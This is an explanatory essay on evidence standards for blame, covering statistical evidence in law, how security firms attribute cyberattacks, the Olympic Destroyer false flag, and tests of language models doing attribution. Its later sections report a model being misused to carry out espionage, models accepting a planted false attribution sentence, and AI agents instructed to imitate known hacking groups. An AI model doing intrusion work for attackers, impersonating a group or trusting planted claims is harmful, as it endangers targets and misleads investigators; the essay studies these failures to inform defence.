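Enoch and colleagues explain the difference by whether a belief is sensitive, meaning that the person would probably not have held it if it were false. Someone with one ticket in a huge lottery can be almost certain from the odds that it lost, but would be just as certain if it had won. Someone who checks the numbers in a newspaper would probably have noticed a win. People tend to say that only the newspaper reader knows the ticket lost, even when the chance of error is the same.

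The platform's belief about Ines is like that of the ticket holder who hasn't checked. If she had been honest, the platform would still have accused her, because her account would still have been new and she would still have used a VPN and worked at night. A finding based on undelivered phones would be sensitive, since an honest seller's records would probably show deliveries.

Enoch and colleagues nevertheless deny that courts should prefer sensitive evidence for its own sake. They ask readers to choose between two criminal justice systems for their children. One convicts only on evidence that amounts to knowledge, while the other convicts fewer innocent people. Choosing the first, they write, would be "an objectionable kind of epistemological fetishism". *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, a later paper revisiting their 2012 argument, makes the same objection. If the platform's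 profile accused fewer innocent people than a review of sales records, that would be a strong reason to use the profile.

Enoch and colleagues base their own case against bare statistics on incentives. If a court will convict everyone at the stadium because 98% of them sneaked in, a spectator gains nothing by buying a ticket. Similarly, Ines gains nothing by delivering her phones if the platform will accuse her for resembling scammers, and a scammer with an old account and regular hours has less to fear. The argument is weaker if the profile is secret, since people can't respond to a rule they don't know about. Enoch and colleagues make a similar point about DNA evidence, which they think is less troubling partly because criminals rarely know in advance whether a sample will match them.

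Ross's *Recent Work on the Proof Paradox* raises another difficulty with sensitivity. A court can convict an innocent defendant on excellent evidence, for instance when several convincing witnesses are all mistaken. The court seems to have done nothing wrong, but its verdict wasn't sensitive, because the defendant's innocence didn't prevent the conviction. A platform could avoid this problem by applying the test to types of evidence instead of individual verdicts, and asking whether evidence of a given type is usually different when the person is innocent.

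Ross also describes Smith's proposal that a verdict needs evidence that would call for an explanation if it turned out to be misleading. If Ines fits the profile but turns out to be honest, there is nothing to explain, because about four in every 100 people who fit it are honest. If delivery records had wrongly shown that she sent nothing, someone would have to find out why, and might discover a fault that affects other sellers. With the profile, the platform can only say that it was unlucky, which gives it little to correct and Ines little to challenge.

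Another reason to demand more before calling someone malicious than before making them pay compensation may be that the label blames them. According to Ross, Buchak and Littlejohn think blame requires an outright belief that someone did wrong, not just high confidence. Enoch and colleagues leave open whether blame requires sensitive evidence. The profile supports only the statement that "accounts like this one are often fraudulent," which doesn't blame anyone.

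### In defence of thresholds

Some defenders of probability thresholds think the intuition about the rodeo is a bias. Witnesses and fingerprint examiners make plenty of mistakes, and relying on them over good statistics may lead to more wrongful verdicts. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) also argues that reasons unrelated to accuracy don't show that statistics are insufficient to establish legal responsibility.

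Courts sometimes rely on statistics when nothing better is available. Ross cites British cases in which workers became ill after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could show which exposure caused the disease, so the courts accepted evidence about risk instead. Some American courts have divided liability for a harmful drug among manufacturers by market share, because patients couldn't tell whose product they had taken. These cases are good reasons not to ban bare statistics everywhere, but they offer little support for accusing Ines. The employers had exposed the workers and the manufacturers had sold the drug, whereas Ines may have done nothing at all.

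Other defenders keep the threshold but question whether the probability has reached it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kaye argues that having nothing but statistics is itself suspicious and should lower the probability. Nance holds that a court shouldn't find against someone when evidence it would reasonably expect to see is missing. These replies are hard to apply to the rodeo puzzle, which assumes no other evidence exists, but they work well in the platform's case, because it has Ines's messages, payments and delivery records and hasn't looked at them.

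The 96% also depends on which group the platform puts Ines in. She is one of the new night-time phone sellers, but she is also one of the students with a verified university email address, among whom scammers may be rare. Critics reply that all evidence, even a witness's testimony, requires choosing a comparison group. Still, if equally sensible groupings would give very different answers, the platform should not treat the 96% as a measurement of how likely she is to be a scammer.

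The cost rule can account for part of the fairness objection. If many platforms use similar profiles, their mistakes will repeatedly fall on the same honest people. Ines may lose her shop, payment account and advertising at once, so C_false is larger than it would be for a random error. Some profiles also pick out nationalities or other social groups, whose innocent members then face a greater risk of accusation than everyone else. Raising C_false raises the threshold. Thomson would still object to the profile, however high its probability, but in practice defenders of thresholds and followers of Thomson would usually both tell the platform to look at what Ines has actually done.

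Checking Ines's sales records could easily change the verdict. Based on the profile, the odds are 24 to 1 that she is a scammer. Suppose the records show that a series of phones she sold reached their buyers, and that such a record is 50 times more common among honest sellers than among scammers who fit the profile. The odds then fall to about 1 to 2, and the probability that she is a scammer drops from 96% to about 32%.

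## How do human investigators decide whom to blame for a cyberattack?

Ines's platform could check her story against its own sales records. Cyberattack investigators rarely have such direct evidence. Their suspects are often abroad, work through rented servers and stolen accounts, and sometimes leave clues that point to somebody else. Security companies therefore take longer to decide whom to blame. Their analysts first collect traces, group related incidents under a temporary label and test rival explanations, and they may never name an actor.

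Two security companies have published their procedures for attributing cyberattacks. Hilt's *Threat Attribution Framework* describes the one at TrendAI, part of Trend Micro. Unit 42, the threat intelligence team at Palo Alto Networks, published its own in July 2025.

### From traces to a name

Both teams sort their evidence with the Diamond Model, which divides an intrusion into four parts: the adversary, its capabilities (such as malware), its infrastructure (such as servers and domains) and the victim. This makes gaps in the evidence obvious. An analyst who found Harrow Freight's domain in a malicious file could enter it under infrastructure but would still have nothing to enter under adversary. Hilt writes that one indicator is never enough to attribute an attack, and that several may not be either, because attackers rent the same servers, buy the same malware and copy one another's techniques.

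Unit 42 starts by grouping related events, normally at least two, into an "activity cluster". In its example, a phishing email to one financial institution carries a malicious file, another institution reports an infection by the same file, and a blog post links that file to a suspected phishing campaign. The analyst has to write down why these events belong together, but doesn't have to know who caused them. Each cluster gets a code such as CL-STA-0001, in which STA stands for suspected state sponsorship.

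A cluster becomes a "temporary threat group" once analysts are confident that a single actor is behind it. They normally watch it for at least six months first, to avoid grouping unrelated attacks that look alike. They also compare details such as the exact commands the attackers type and how they configure their servers. Unit 42 will move faster if a major incident produces a lot of good evidence. It requires high confidence, several reliable sources and multiple pieces of evidence for each part of the diamond before it gives the group a permanent name. A review board drawn from several research teams checks the findings before each promotion. According to Anvilogic, another security company, Unit 42 published one group as a cluster in June 2023, made it a temporary group in May 2024 and later named it Phantom Taurus.

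Even a permanent name is usually a pseudonym. A company that uses the name "Phantom Taurus" is saying that one actor carried out a series of attacks, but it needs more evidence to say which government or which people that actor is. Temporary labels can still reveal what kind of actor a company suspects. TrendAI uses names like SHADOW-EARTH-007 for clusters, and Hilt writes that such a name "is not a claim of attribution". But "Earth" is TrendAI's code for espionage and state-directed intelligence collection, so anyone who knows the code can tell that the company suspects a government. Both companies also have a code for an unknown motive, which would be a sensible default for an automated system.

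### Grading the evidence

Analysts at both companies grade evidence with the Admiralty System. They rate the reliability of the source from A to F and the credibility of the information from 1 to 6. The two grades are separate because a source's reliability does not determine whether a particular piece of information is true.

TrendAI assigns grades to common types of evidence in advance. A custom malware loader (a program that installs other malware) gets A2, close to the top, because it takes effort to build and attackers tend to keep using it. An IP address gets only D4. TrendAI's analysts can't change these grades during an investigation, and their confidence rises only as evidence accumulates in different parts of the diamond. Unit 42 also has default grades but lets analysts adjust them if they explain why. For example, an IP address starts with a credibility of 4, but analysts can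 give it a better score if the malware has the address in its settings and they can see live traffic to it.

Fixed grades prevent analysts from upgrading whichever clue suits their favourite theory, but they leave out context. If a grade depends only on the type of evidence, a domain that receives stolen data gets the same grade as one that merely appears in a list of sites the malware can read. That was the distinction that mattered for MeetingTV. Unit 42's approach lets analysts account for this difference, provided that someone checks their explanations.

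Both companies also use the credibility number for two different things. It is supposed to show whether information is true, but they lower it for IP addresses because an address is weak evidence of who was using it, even though a log entry showing that a computer contacted the address may be accurate. It would be clearer to record whether something happened separately from how strongly it points to the suspect, which a likelihood ratio measures. Neither framework reports how often evidence of a particular grade has led to the right group, so nobody can convert several A2 grades into a probability.

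The grades don't rule out other suspects, so TrendAI's analysts also use analysis of competing hypotheses. They build the best alternative explanation they can and try to eliminate it. Their confidence in the original explanation rises only if the evidence eliminates the alternative. They can ignore any clue that fits every suspect equally well, even a striking one. Unit 42's analysts ask whether the attackers might have chosen their victims to implicate someone else. They also investigate any sudden change in methods, which could mean that the analysts have mixed up two actors.

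### Probability and confidence

Unit 42 requires any public statement that links an attack to a named actor to convey how confident it is, and it follows the standard for American intelligence agencies. That standard is a directive known as ICD 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) gives analysts two sets of terms for probability and advises them not to mix the two:

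| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The bands are useful partly because ordinary readers interpret these words differently. Someone who reads that a company was "likely" behind an attack may not realise that the chance it is innocent could be as high as 45%.

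Confidence, unlike probability, describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. Suppose two analysts both think there is a 70% chance that a certain group carried out an attack. The first has studied months of server logs, while the second has a single tip from an informant. The second analyst should have lower confidence, because one more piece of evidence could easily change the estimate. The cost rule for accusations uses only the probability, but low confidence is a reason to keep investigating before applying the rule.

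ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers may confuse them. British officials don't follow this rule. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) states in one sentence "with high confidence" that a Russian unit "almost certainly (95%+)" carried out a list of attacks. Readers could easily think the two phrases mean the same thing.

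The American directive didn't define levels of confidence, and analysts and agencies have interpreted them inconsistently, according to the National Intelligence University. An experienced analyst in The Cipher Brief says that seven bands of probability are too many and that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written and edited used the framework. An AI system could always use the prescribed terms, but they would be only as accurate as its probability estimates.

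### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware shut down display monitors and Wi-Fi and took the Games' website offline, so visitors couldn't print their tickets. It also disabled the lifts and gates at a ski resort. Researchers named the malware Olympic Destroyer, and within days they had found clues pointing to China, North Korea and Russia.

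The clues pointing to China came from Intezer Labs, an Israeli company whose software looks for similarities between programs. Cisco Talos, the networking company Cisco's research team, reviewed them later that month. Olympic Destroyer shared 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool used by a Chinese group called APT3. But APT3 had based its tool on Mimikatz, a program that anyone can download, so the attackers might have done the same. Intezer had also found a function for generating encryption keys that, as far as it knew, only another Chinese group had ever used. Talos thought this might be a real slip by the attackers, but it was only one function.

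Other clues suggested a link to NotPetya, malware that the United States and Britain blamed on the Russian military at around the same time. Olympic Destroyer spread through networks in a similar way. Microsoft announced that it also contained EternalRomance, a hacking technique used in NotPetya, but withdrew the claim a couple of days later. Talos found that Olympic Destroyer did contain fragments of a publicly available attack program, which it loaded but never used. The attackers may have planted the fragments to mislead researchers, or left them behind after abandoning a feature.

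The evidence against North Korea looked much stronger. Olympic Destroyer searched for a file called evtchk.txt, and the Lazarus group, which researchers widely believe to be North Korean, had used a file called evtchk.bat when it robbed Bangladesh's central bank. Both sets of malware also destroyed large files by wiping only the beginning of each one. Talos pointed out that other researchers had already published both details, so anyone could have copied them.

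Then Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found what looked like proof. Microsoft's programming tools add a hidden record, called a Rich header, to most Windows programs, listing the tools used to build them. *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, reports that the header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component exactly matched one in earlier Lazarus malware. It matched no other file Kaspersky knew of, harmless or malicious.

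Such a match would have a very high likelihood ratio if attackers never forged these headers, but the possibility of forgery limits it. Suppose one in 20 other groups capable of the attack would have planted a Lazarus header. The match would then be at most 20 times as likely if Lazarus was guilty as if it was innocent, however rare the header was. Analysts using a fixed grading system could easily overlook this, because few people had studied Rich headers and there was little reason to expect a fake.

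Some of Kaspersky's researchers were suspicious because the rest of the attack didn't look like Lazarus's work. Lazarus protected its malware with passwords of more than 30 characters and never stored them in the program. Olympic Destroyer's password was "123", and it was stored in the code. North Korea also had little reason to attack the ceremony, which Kim Jong-un's sister attended.

The researchers therefore checked the header against the program. According to Securelist, the header indicated that the attackers had used Visual Studio 6, a set of programming tools from the 1990s. But the program referred to a Windows component that didn't exist when those tools came out, and it began with instructions that only the 2010 version produces. Somebody had copied the header from a Lazarus file. Kaspersky later found another version of the malware, apparently built in a hurry after the attack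 on the ski resort had begun. In that version, the attackers seem to have forgotten to fake the header.

This discovery turned the best evidence against Lazarus into evidence that someone was framing it. Kaspersky considered whether Lazarus might have framed itself, hoping researchers would spot the forgery and clear it. But that would have been a strange gamble, since the attackers couldn't know how thoroughly anyone would look.

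Ruling out Lazarus still didn't identify the attackers. Kaspersky noticed that they had used the same hosting and privacy services as Sofacy, a Russian group, but thought that someone might be framing Sofacy too. Five days after the attack, the intelligence company Recorded Future had been similarly cautious in *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), declining to name anyone and suggesting that the odd mixture of clues might be deliberate. Abstaining that early was better than any of the attributions based on shared code.

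In October 2020 the United States charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over Olympic Destroyer, NotPetya and other attacks. Researchers call this unit Sandworm. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive* (2020), two of the six had helped write Olympic Destroyer, and the motive was the ban on Russian athletes competing under their own flag. The UK government blamed the same unit that day and said it had tried to pass for North Korean and Chinese hackers. The law presumes the officers innocent unless a court convicts them.

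The American government had probably suspected Russia much earlier. Less than three weeks after the attack, two anonymous officials told *The Washington Post* that Russian military spies were responsible. Kaspersky dismissed such reports as rumours because they contained nothing anyone could verify. The officials' claim matched the eventual charges, while much of the published technical evidence had been misleading. Governments can have better evidence than outside researchers, but outsiders could not tell whether this anonymous claim was true.

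### Should governments have to show their evidence?

Three years before the attack on the Olympics, the UN Group of Governmental Experts (2015) agreed that governments should substantiate their accusations against other countries, and that tracing an attack to a country's territory or computers might not be enough to blame that country. Kaspersky, for example, traced the Olympics attackers to a server in Argentina. Someone had bought it from a Bulgarian company through a VPN service's internet address in Norway, but none of this was evidence against any of the three countries.

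The group didn't specify what counts as substantiation. *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (Eichensehr, 2020) proposes a rule of international law requiring a government that publicly accuses another of a cyberattack to provide enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate the claim. The rule governs how much evidence a government must disclose rather than setting a standard of proof, so a government whose intelligence agency was 99% certain would still break it by publishing nothing.

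The United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands have resisted such a rule, arguing that public attribution is a political decision. Eichensehr agrees that a government may choose to stay silent, but argues that one that accuses another country should back up the accusation, because others may act on it. When the United States and its allies blamed NotPetya on the Russian military, insurers cited exclusions for war and refused to pay companies that had lost hundreds of millions of dollars. Eichensehr does not think criminal charges solve the problem either. American prosecutors need only probable cause to bring charges, far less than they need for a conviction, and international law may require more evidence when one government accuses another.

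The main objection to publishing evidence is that it can expose its source. If a government reveals that it intercepted the attackers' messages, they will change how they communicate, and if it has an informant, disclosure could get the informant killed. Talos observed that organisations with this kind of intelligence may be the least willing to share it. Attackers also learn from published technical evidence what to fake next time. For example, anyone who read Kaspersky's explanation of the Rich header knows to make a forged header match the program.

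These are good reasons to withhold some evidence, but Eichensehr's rule doesn't require a government to publish everything. It could release the traces that outside researchers can test and keep the intercepts secret. Kaspersky did something like this when it masked parts of addresses and names in its public report and gave the full details to law enforcement and paying customers. A real drawback of the rule is that it would prevent a public accusation when the only evidence is secret, though the government could still warn potential victims privately. The rule would have barred the government from officially giving the account that the anonymous officials gave.

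Publishing evidence can also make an accuser's identity less important. Kaspersky is a Russian company, and some readers might not trust it to investigate an attack that others were blaming on Russia. But it published the fingerprints of the files it had examined, so anyone with copies could compare the header with the code. Securelist makes the general point that outsiders with access to technical evidence can find gaps and inconsistencies in it. For a related reason, Eichensehr wants many governments, companies and researchers to keep making attributions, and wants any new international body to add to their work instead of replacing it.

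### What only the platform can see

When an attack or propaganda campaign happens on a company's own service, outsiders may have almost no evidence to check. Thomas (2024), in *Generative AI Will Increase Misinformation About Disinformation*, describes at least 37 X accounts that posted oddly similar messages supporting a former Australian defence minister during a defamation case. News reports suggested that a foreign state was involved, and the politician's lawyer told the court that foreign state actors might be targeting her. Thomas found no evidence of this. The accounts posted about many topics in several countries, and their owner was probably preparing to sell them as fake followers. State operations make up a tiny share of social media activity, which alone should have made reporters cautious. Thomas adds that most credible accusations against states come from platforms or law enforcement,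 because they can see data that independent researchers can't.

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers had used its AI model Claude to spy on about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved important steps. It attributes the campaign to "a Chinese state-sponsored group", code-named GTG-1002, but doesn't explain how Anthropic knew that the hackers were Chinese or worked for a state.

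Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some of the reasons for linking a hacking campaign to the Chinese state in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The hackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and their targets suited the aims of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence that Anthropic couldn't disclose.

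The working hours are weak evidence, because several countries share China's time zone and anyone can look up its holidays. An overlap in infrastructure could be much stronger evidence, depending on whether other groups had access to the same servers. Klein didn't say which servers, so readers can't judge. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could have used a private one, and speculated that they wanted to be noticed. Her question is fair, but people who want to avoid attention also make bad choices, and the oddity hardly outweighs evidence that she hadn't seen.

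Security researchers complained that the report contained no indicators. The Stack contrasted it with a report that the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier, which included indicators and explained why Volexity believed a different group was using language models. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with it. This would help those organisations look for the hackers on their own networks, but it wouldn't necessarily help anyone check the accusation against China, since a list of addresses can show that an attack happened without showing who ordered it.

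Anthropic may well be right. It could see the hackers' accounts and their conversations with Claude, which gave it better evidence than any outside critic had. But its published report fails Eichensehr's test, and even Klein's reasons are too general to corroborate. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attacks, describes the culprit more cautiously as a "likely China nexus" actor. Anthropic could have used similar wording and included Klein's reasons without revealing more than it told CyberScoop.

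### A country left out

Accusers can also claim less than their evidence supports. In February 2026 Unit 42, the threat intelligence team at Palo Alto Networks, reported that hackers had broken into government and critical infrastructure organisations in 37 countries. It named the hackers TGR-STA-1030 and described them as a "state-aligned group that operates out of Asia". Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that a draft had connected the group to Beijing, and that Unit 42's researchers were confident of the connection. They said that executives ordered the wording changed because China had just banned software from Palo Alto and about 14 other American and Israeli security companies. The executives reportedly feared that China would retaliate against the company's staff there or its customers.

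Palo Alto first told Reuters, "Attribution is irrelevant." A spokeswoman, Nicole Hockin, then denied that the wording had anything to do with Chinese procurement rules, called any suggestion otherwise "speculative and false", and said the company had chosen the wording to inform and protect governments as well as possible.

Unit 42 might not have named a country simply because the evidence wasn't ready. Its procedure treats naming a country as part of the final stage, and TGR marks a temporary group. But Hockin's quoted statements don't give this reason, and it doesn't fit the sources' account of the draft. The final report also kept several clues that pointed to China. For example, the hackers worked in a time zone that includes China and turned to Czech government systems after the Czech president met the Dalai Lama. A researcher at another security company, SentinelOne, linked the activity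 to China. None of this proves why Palo Alto changed the wording, if it did, and Reuters' sources were anonymous.

The cost rule shows how fear of retaliation could suppress even a well-supported accusation. Suppose that retaliation would cost the accuser R, whether or not the accusation is true. The threshold becomes:

p > (C_false + R) / (C_false + C_missed)

Once R is as large as C_missed, the threshold reaches 100% and no evidence is enough. This can easily happen when a company considers only its own interests, because the victims of the hacking suffer most of the harm from its silence. A small start-up like MeetingTV can't threaten the company as much as a powerful government can, so the company might need far less evidence to accuse the start-up.

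The Office of the Director of National Intelligence tells American intelligence analysts not to let policy preferences influence their judgements, but the government can still decide not to publish those judgements. A security company could likewise separate deciding whom to blame from deciding what to publish. Its researchers would record whom they blame and how sure they are, and executives could withhold the name but not change the finding. If they withheld it, the report could say that the company had chosen not to identify a country, since a vague phrase like "operates out of Asia" gives readers the impression that the researchers didn't know.

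## How well do language models attribute attacks, and do they know when they are wrong?

The procedures at Unit 42 and TrendAI can take months of analysts' time, which gives security companies a reason to hand some of the work to a language model. Researchers have tested models on two tasks. Models can usually do the easier one, which is to read a finished report and pick out the group named as the attacker. The harder task is to work out who was responsible from a description of an attack that leaves out the name, and the better models score from about 30% to nearly 90% on it, depending on the test. Where researchers have also measured the models' confidence, it has been a poor guide to which answers were right.

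### Finding the name in a report

*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 real threat reports, which covered 86 groups and averaged about 3,000 words. Earlier papers had claimed precision as high as 97%, but those whose inputs Mezzi and colleagues could measure had used single sentences or short paragraphs. Full reports are harder because they often mention other groups, such as one that used the same method years earlier.

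The three models named the right group 87–89% of the time. When they also had to give the campaign's start date, they were right 72–77% of the time. Showing them worked examples made them slightly worse at naming groups, and further training on some of the reports cut GPT-4o's score from 87% to 68%. In a separate test, the models had to identify a group's country of origin from its name and description. They were wrong in 22–30% of cases, a high error rate for a claim that can cause a diplomatic dispute.

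Mezzi and colleagues also put each question to the models ten times, using the settings that should make answers most repeatable. Average scores for reading reports varied by at most two percentage points. The researchers consider this inconsistent, but the variation is small, and for group names it was often too small to see. A bigger worry is that a model can give the same wrong answer all ten times.

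*From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) tested newer models on the same collection in October 2026. The two cheaper models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, found 96–98% of the responsible groups, but only about a third of the names they listed were in the answer key. That share isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's result, because Qian counted every name a model produced, while Mezzi and colleagues used a narrower scoring rule. The larger GPT-6.1-Sol did about as well as DeepSeek's model at identifying groups.

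Across groups, software flaws and attack techniques, only 1.2% of these wrong answers had no basis in the report. About 66% were names that the report mentioned only as background, and another 20% were relevant to the attack but missing from the answer key. Language models sorted the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain. MeetingTV fits the same pattern, since its domain really was in the code that Koi analysed. An operator who checks only for hallucinations would miss most errors of this kind.

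Qian then added a single false sentence to each of 45 test cases, attributing the attack to the wrong organisation. DeepSeek's model accepted the false attribution in 73% of cases and GLM in 96%, and both were about as confident in the planted answers as in true ones. Qian didn't run this experiment on GPT-6.1-Sol. In one sense the models' answers were correct, since a system that extracts a report's claims should extract the false ones too. But it is dangerous for another system to treat an extracted claim as an independent finding. A model that read Koi's original report could have accurately extracted its accusation against MeetingTV, and a blocklist could then have counted the model as a second source.

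### Naming the attackers from a description

*AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can identify the group behind an attack from a report that doesn't name it. GPT-5 rewrote 100 published reports as lists of facts, replacing the group's name with "they", and human reviewers looked for remaining giveaways. Of the 12 models tested, GPT-5 scored highest, at 39%, and the open models scored 15–26%.

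GPT-5's score rose to 63% when it could search the web. This may partly reflect better reasoning, but the model could also have found the original report. One sample question lists the names of the group's malware and several of its web addresses, and searching for those would probably lead to the company that had already attributed the attack. Finding an existing attribution can save an analyst time, but it adds no new evidence about who carried out the attack.

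In September 2026, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, compared newer models on AthenaBench and on its predecessor, which Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2024), in *CTIBench*, had introduced. The scores differ enormously:

| Model | Test | Correct | Date of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AthenaBench | 31% | November 2025 |
| GPT-4o | AthenaBench | 35% | November 2025 |
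| GPT-5 | AthenaBench | 39% | November 2025 |
| GPT-5 with web search | AthenaBench | 63% | November 2025 |
| GPT-5.4 | AthenaBench | 33% | September 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | AthenaBench | 47% | September 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | CTIBench, strict scoring | 74% | September 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | CTIBench, strict scoring | 86% | September 2026 |

AthenaBench has only 100 questions, so its scores have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and GPT-5.4 isn't necessarily worse than GPT-5. The difference between the two tests is far too large to be due to chance. Berriche and colleagues also found that the tests ranked the same ten models quite differently. None of these scores covers the GPT-6 models, which may do much better.

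Deciding what counts as a correct answer is part of the difficulty. Security companies give the same group different names, so a fair test has to accept "Fancy Bear" for APT28. CTIBench's more lenient scoring also gives credit for naming a related group, which raises GPT-5.4's score to 86% and Sonnet 4.6's to 94%. That might be reasonable in a test of general knowledge, but an accusation against a related group is still false. APT28 and Sandworm, for example, are different units of Russian military intelligence. Confusing them could lead a prosecutor to charge the wrong officers, even if it might not matter to a government that only wants to blame Russia.

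Training a model specially to attribute attacks may help. *CyLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4o identified 40% of the attackers in one test, while a much smaller model that its developers had adapted for threat intelligence identified 84%. But in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), the newer GPT-5 linked 89% of cases to the right actor, while the best of seven other specialised models linked 77%.

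### Common tools and planted clues

To find out why models fail, Meng and colleagues studied GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and a dozen other models on a wide range of security tasks, and sorted their errors into 15 types within three broad families.

In the first family, the model relies on things that merely tend to occur together. It might treat Mimikatz, a freely available program, as one group's signature because many reports describe that group using it. Olympic Destroyer's apparent link to a Chinese group had the same weakness.

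The second family comes from sources that contradict one another, often because one is out of date. Meng and colleagues give the example of MOVEit, a file-transfer program that attackers exploited in 2023. The attack was first attributed to a group called Silence because the evidence included a program associated with that group. Later evidence pointed only to another group, Cl0p. A model that retrieves both accounts has to treat the second as replacing the first.

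The third family involves unfamiliar cases. Models learn more about some regions, languages and groups than others, and may attribute a new attack to a culprit from their training data. Specialised models were particularly prone to this.

Models also had trouble with false flags, which are clues that attackers plant to implicate someone else. Meng and colleagues measured this with F1, which combines precision with the share of false flags found and runs from 0 to 1. GPT-5 scored 0.68, Claude Sonnet 4 0.50 and Gemini 2.5 0.49. GPT-5 would therefore often miss a planted clue or suspect a genuine one, even though it was good at linking attacks to actors in the same study.

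One remedy is to change details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the date of a report, and see whether the model names someone else. If it does, the system can lower its confidence or abstain. Such checks improved GPT-5's false-flag score by about 0.09. The method also treats the victim's industry and location as irrelevant, which is more debatable, because human investigators reasonably ask who would want to attack them. An answer that never changes can also still be wrong, since changing the date on a report about Olympic Destroyer wouldn't have exposed the forged Lazarus header.

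### Imitating a known group

A language model can also help an attacker look like somebody else. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (June 2026) instructed agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to behave like one of five well-documented groups, including Lazarus and Sandworm. The instructions drew on each group's public profile in MITRE's catalogue. Across 20 experiments, the agents attacked two isolated practice networks defended by other AI agents.

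All ten attacks on one network succeeded, and between 55% and 80% of the techniques observed in them also appeared in the profile of the group that the agent was imitating. On the other network, the defences stopped the agents early or held them to a stalemate, and the agents showed little of the behaviour of their assigned groups. In all 20 experiments the agents began with the same generic behaviour, so a defender who saw only the opening stages couldn't have told an agent imitating Lazarus from one imitating Sandworm.

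Balassone and colleagues conclude that someone could plausibly mistake the imitations for the real groups, but the figures alone don't establish this. A technique can appear in many groups' profiles, so 55% of an undisguised agent's techniques might also have matched Lazarus's profile, and the researchers don't report that comparison. They also didn't ask analysts to identify the attackers. They say the agents' behaviour was so generic that it bore little resemblance to the assigned profiles. The agents used none of the groups' custom malware and made little effort to cover their tracks. All the main experiments relied on one attacking model and one software framework.

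The experiments still show that a matching pattern of behaviour is becoming easier to produce, which should reduce its likelihood ratio. Suppose a group shows a certain pattern in 80% of its attacks and other attackers show it in 4% of theirs. The pattern is then 20 times as likely if the group is responsible. If a fifth of the other attackers start imitating the group and reproduce the pattern in 80% of their attacks, it will appear in about 19% of all attacks by others. The likelihood ratio falls from 20 to about 4, even though the group's own behaviour hasn't changed.

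Ordinary attackers may complicate attribution as much as deliberate imitators do. If many of them use the same AI agent, their attacks will look alike because the agent tends to use certain methods. In eight of the ten successful attacks, the agents took over the defenders' own management software, regardless of which group they were supposed to be. An analyst who saw this repeatedly might attribute the attacks to one group when the attackers shared only a model.

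An automated system therefore shouldn't name anyone on the basis of behaviour alone. It needs evidence that an imitator can't copy from a public profile, such as records showing who controlled a server or an account.

### When a model says "90%"

An unreliable system can still be useful if it knows which of its answers to trust. Researchers test this by grouping answers according to the system's stated confidence and counting how many in each group were right. The result is a reliability table. This one covers 200 accusations by an imaginary system:

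| Stated confidence | Accusations | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 50% | 0 points |
| 70% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0 points |
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 20 points |

The system is well calibrated except at 90% stated confidence, where its answers are no more reliable than those at 70%.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of the gaps, weighted by the number of accusations in each row:

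ECE = (50/200 × 0) + (50/200 × 0) + (100/200 × 0.20) = 0.10

On average, the system's confidence differs from its accuracy by ten percentage points. The ECE does not show the direction of the error, so an underconfident system could get the same score. It also does not measure how well the system separates the guilty from the innocent. If half the suspects are guilty, a system that gives each one a 50% probability of guilt has a perfect ECE of zero but does not help identify who is guilty.

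The Brier score addresses this by looking at each accusation separately. It takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the accusation was true and 0 if it was false, and squares it. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. At 90% confidence, a correct accusation scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and a false one scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The bottom row of the table therefore scores:

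(0.7 × 0.01) + (0.3 × 0.81) = 0.25

The Brier score for the whole table is 0.24, where lower is better. The system would have scored 0.25 by giving a confidence of 50% every time, and 0.21 by giving 70%, its actual accuracy.

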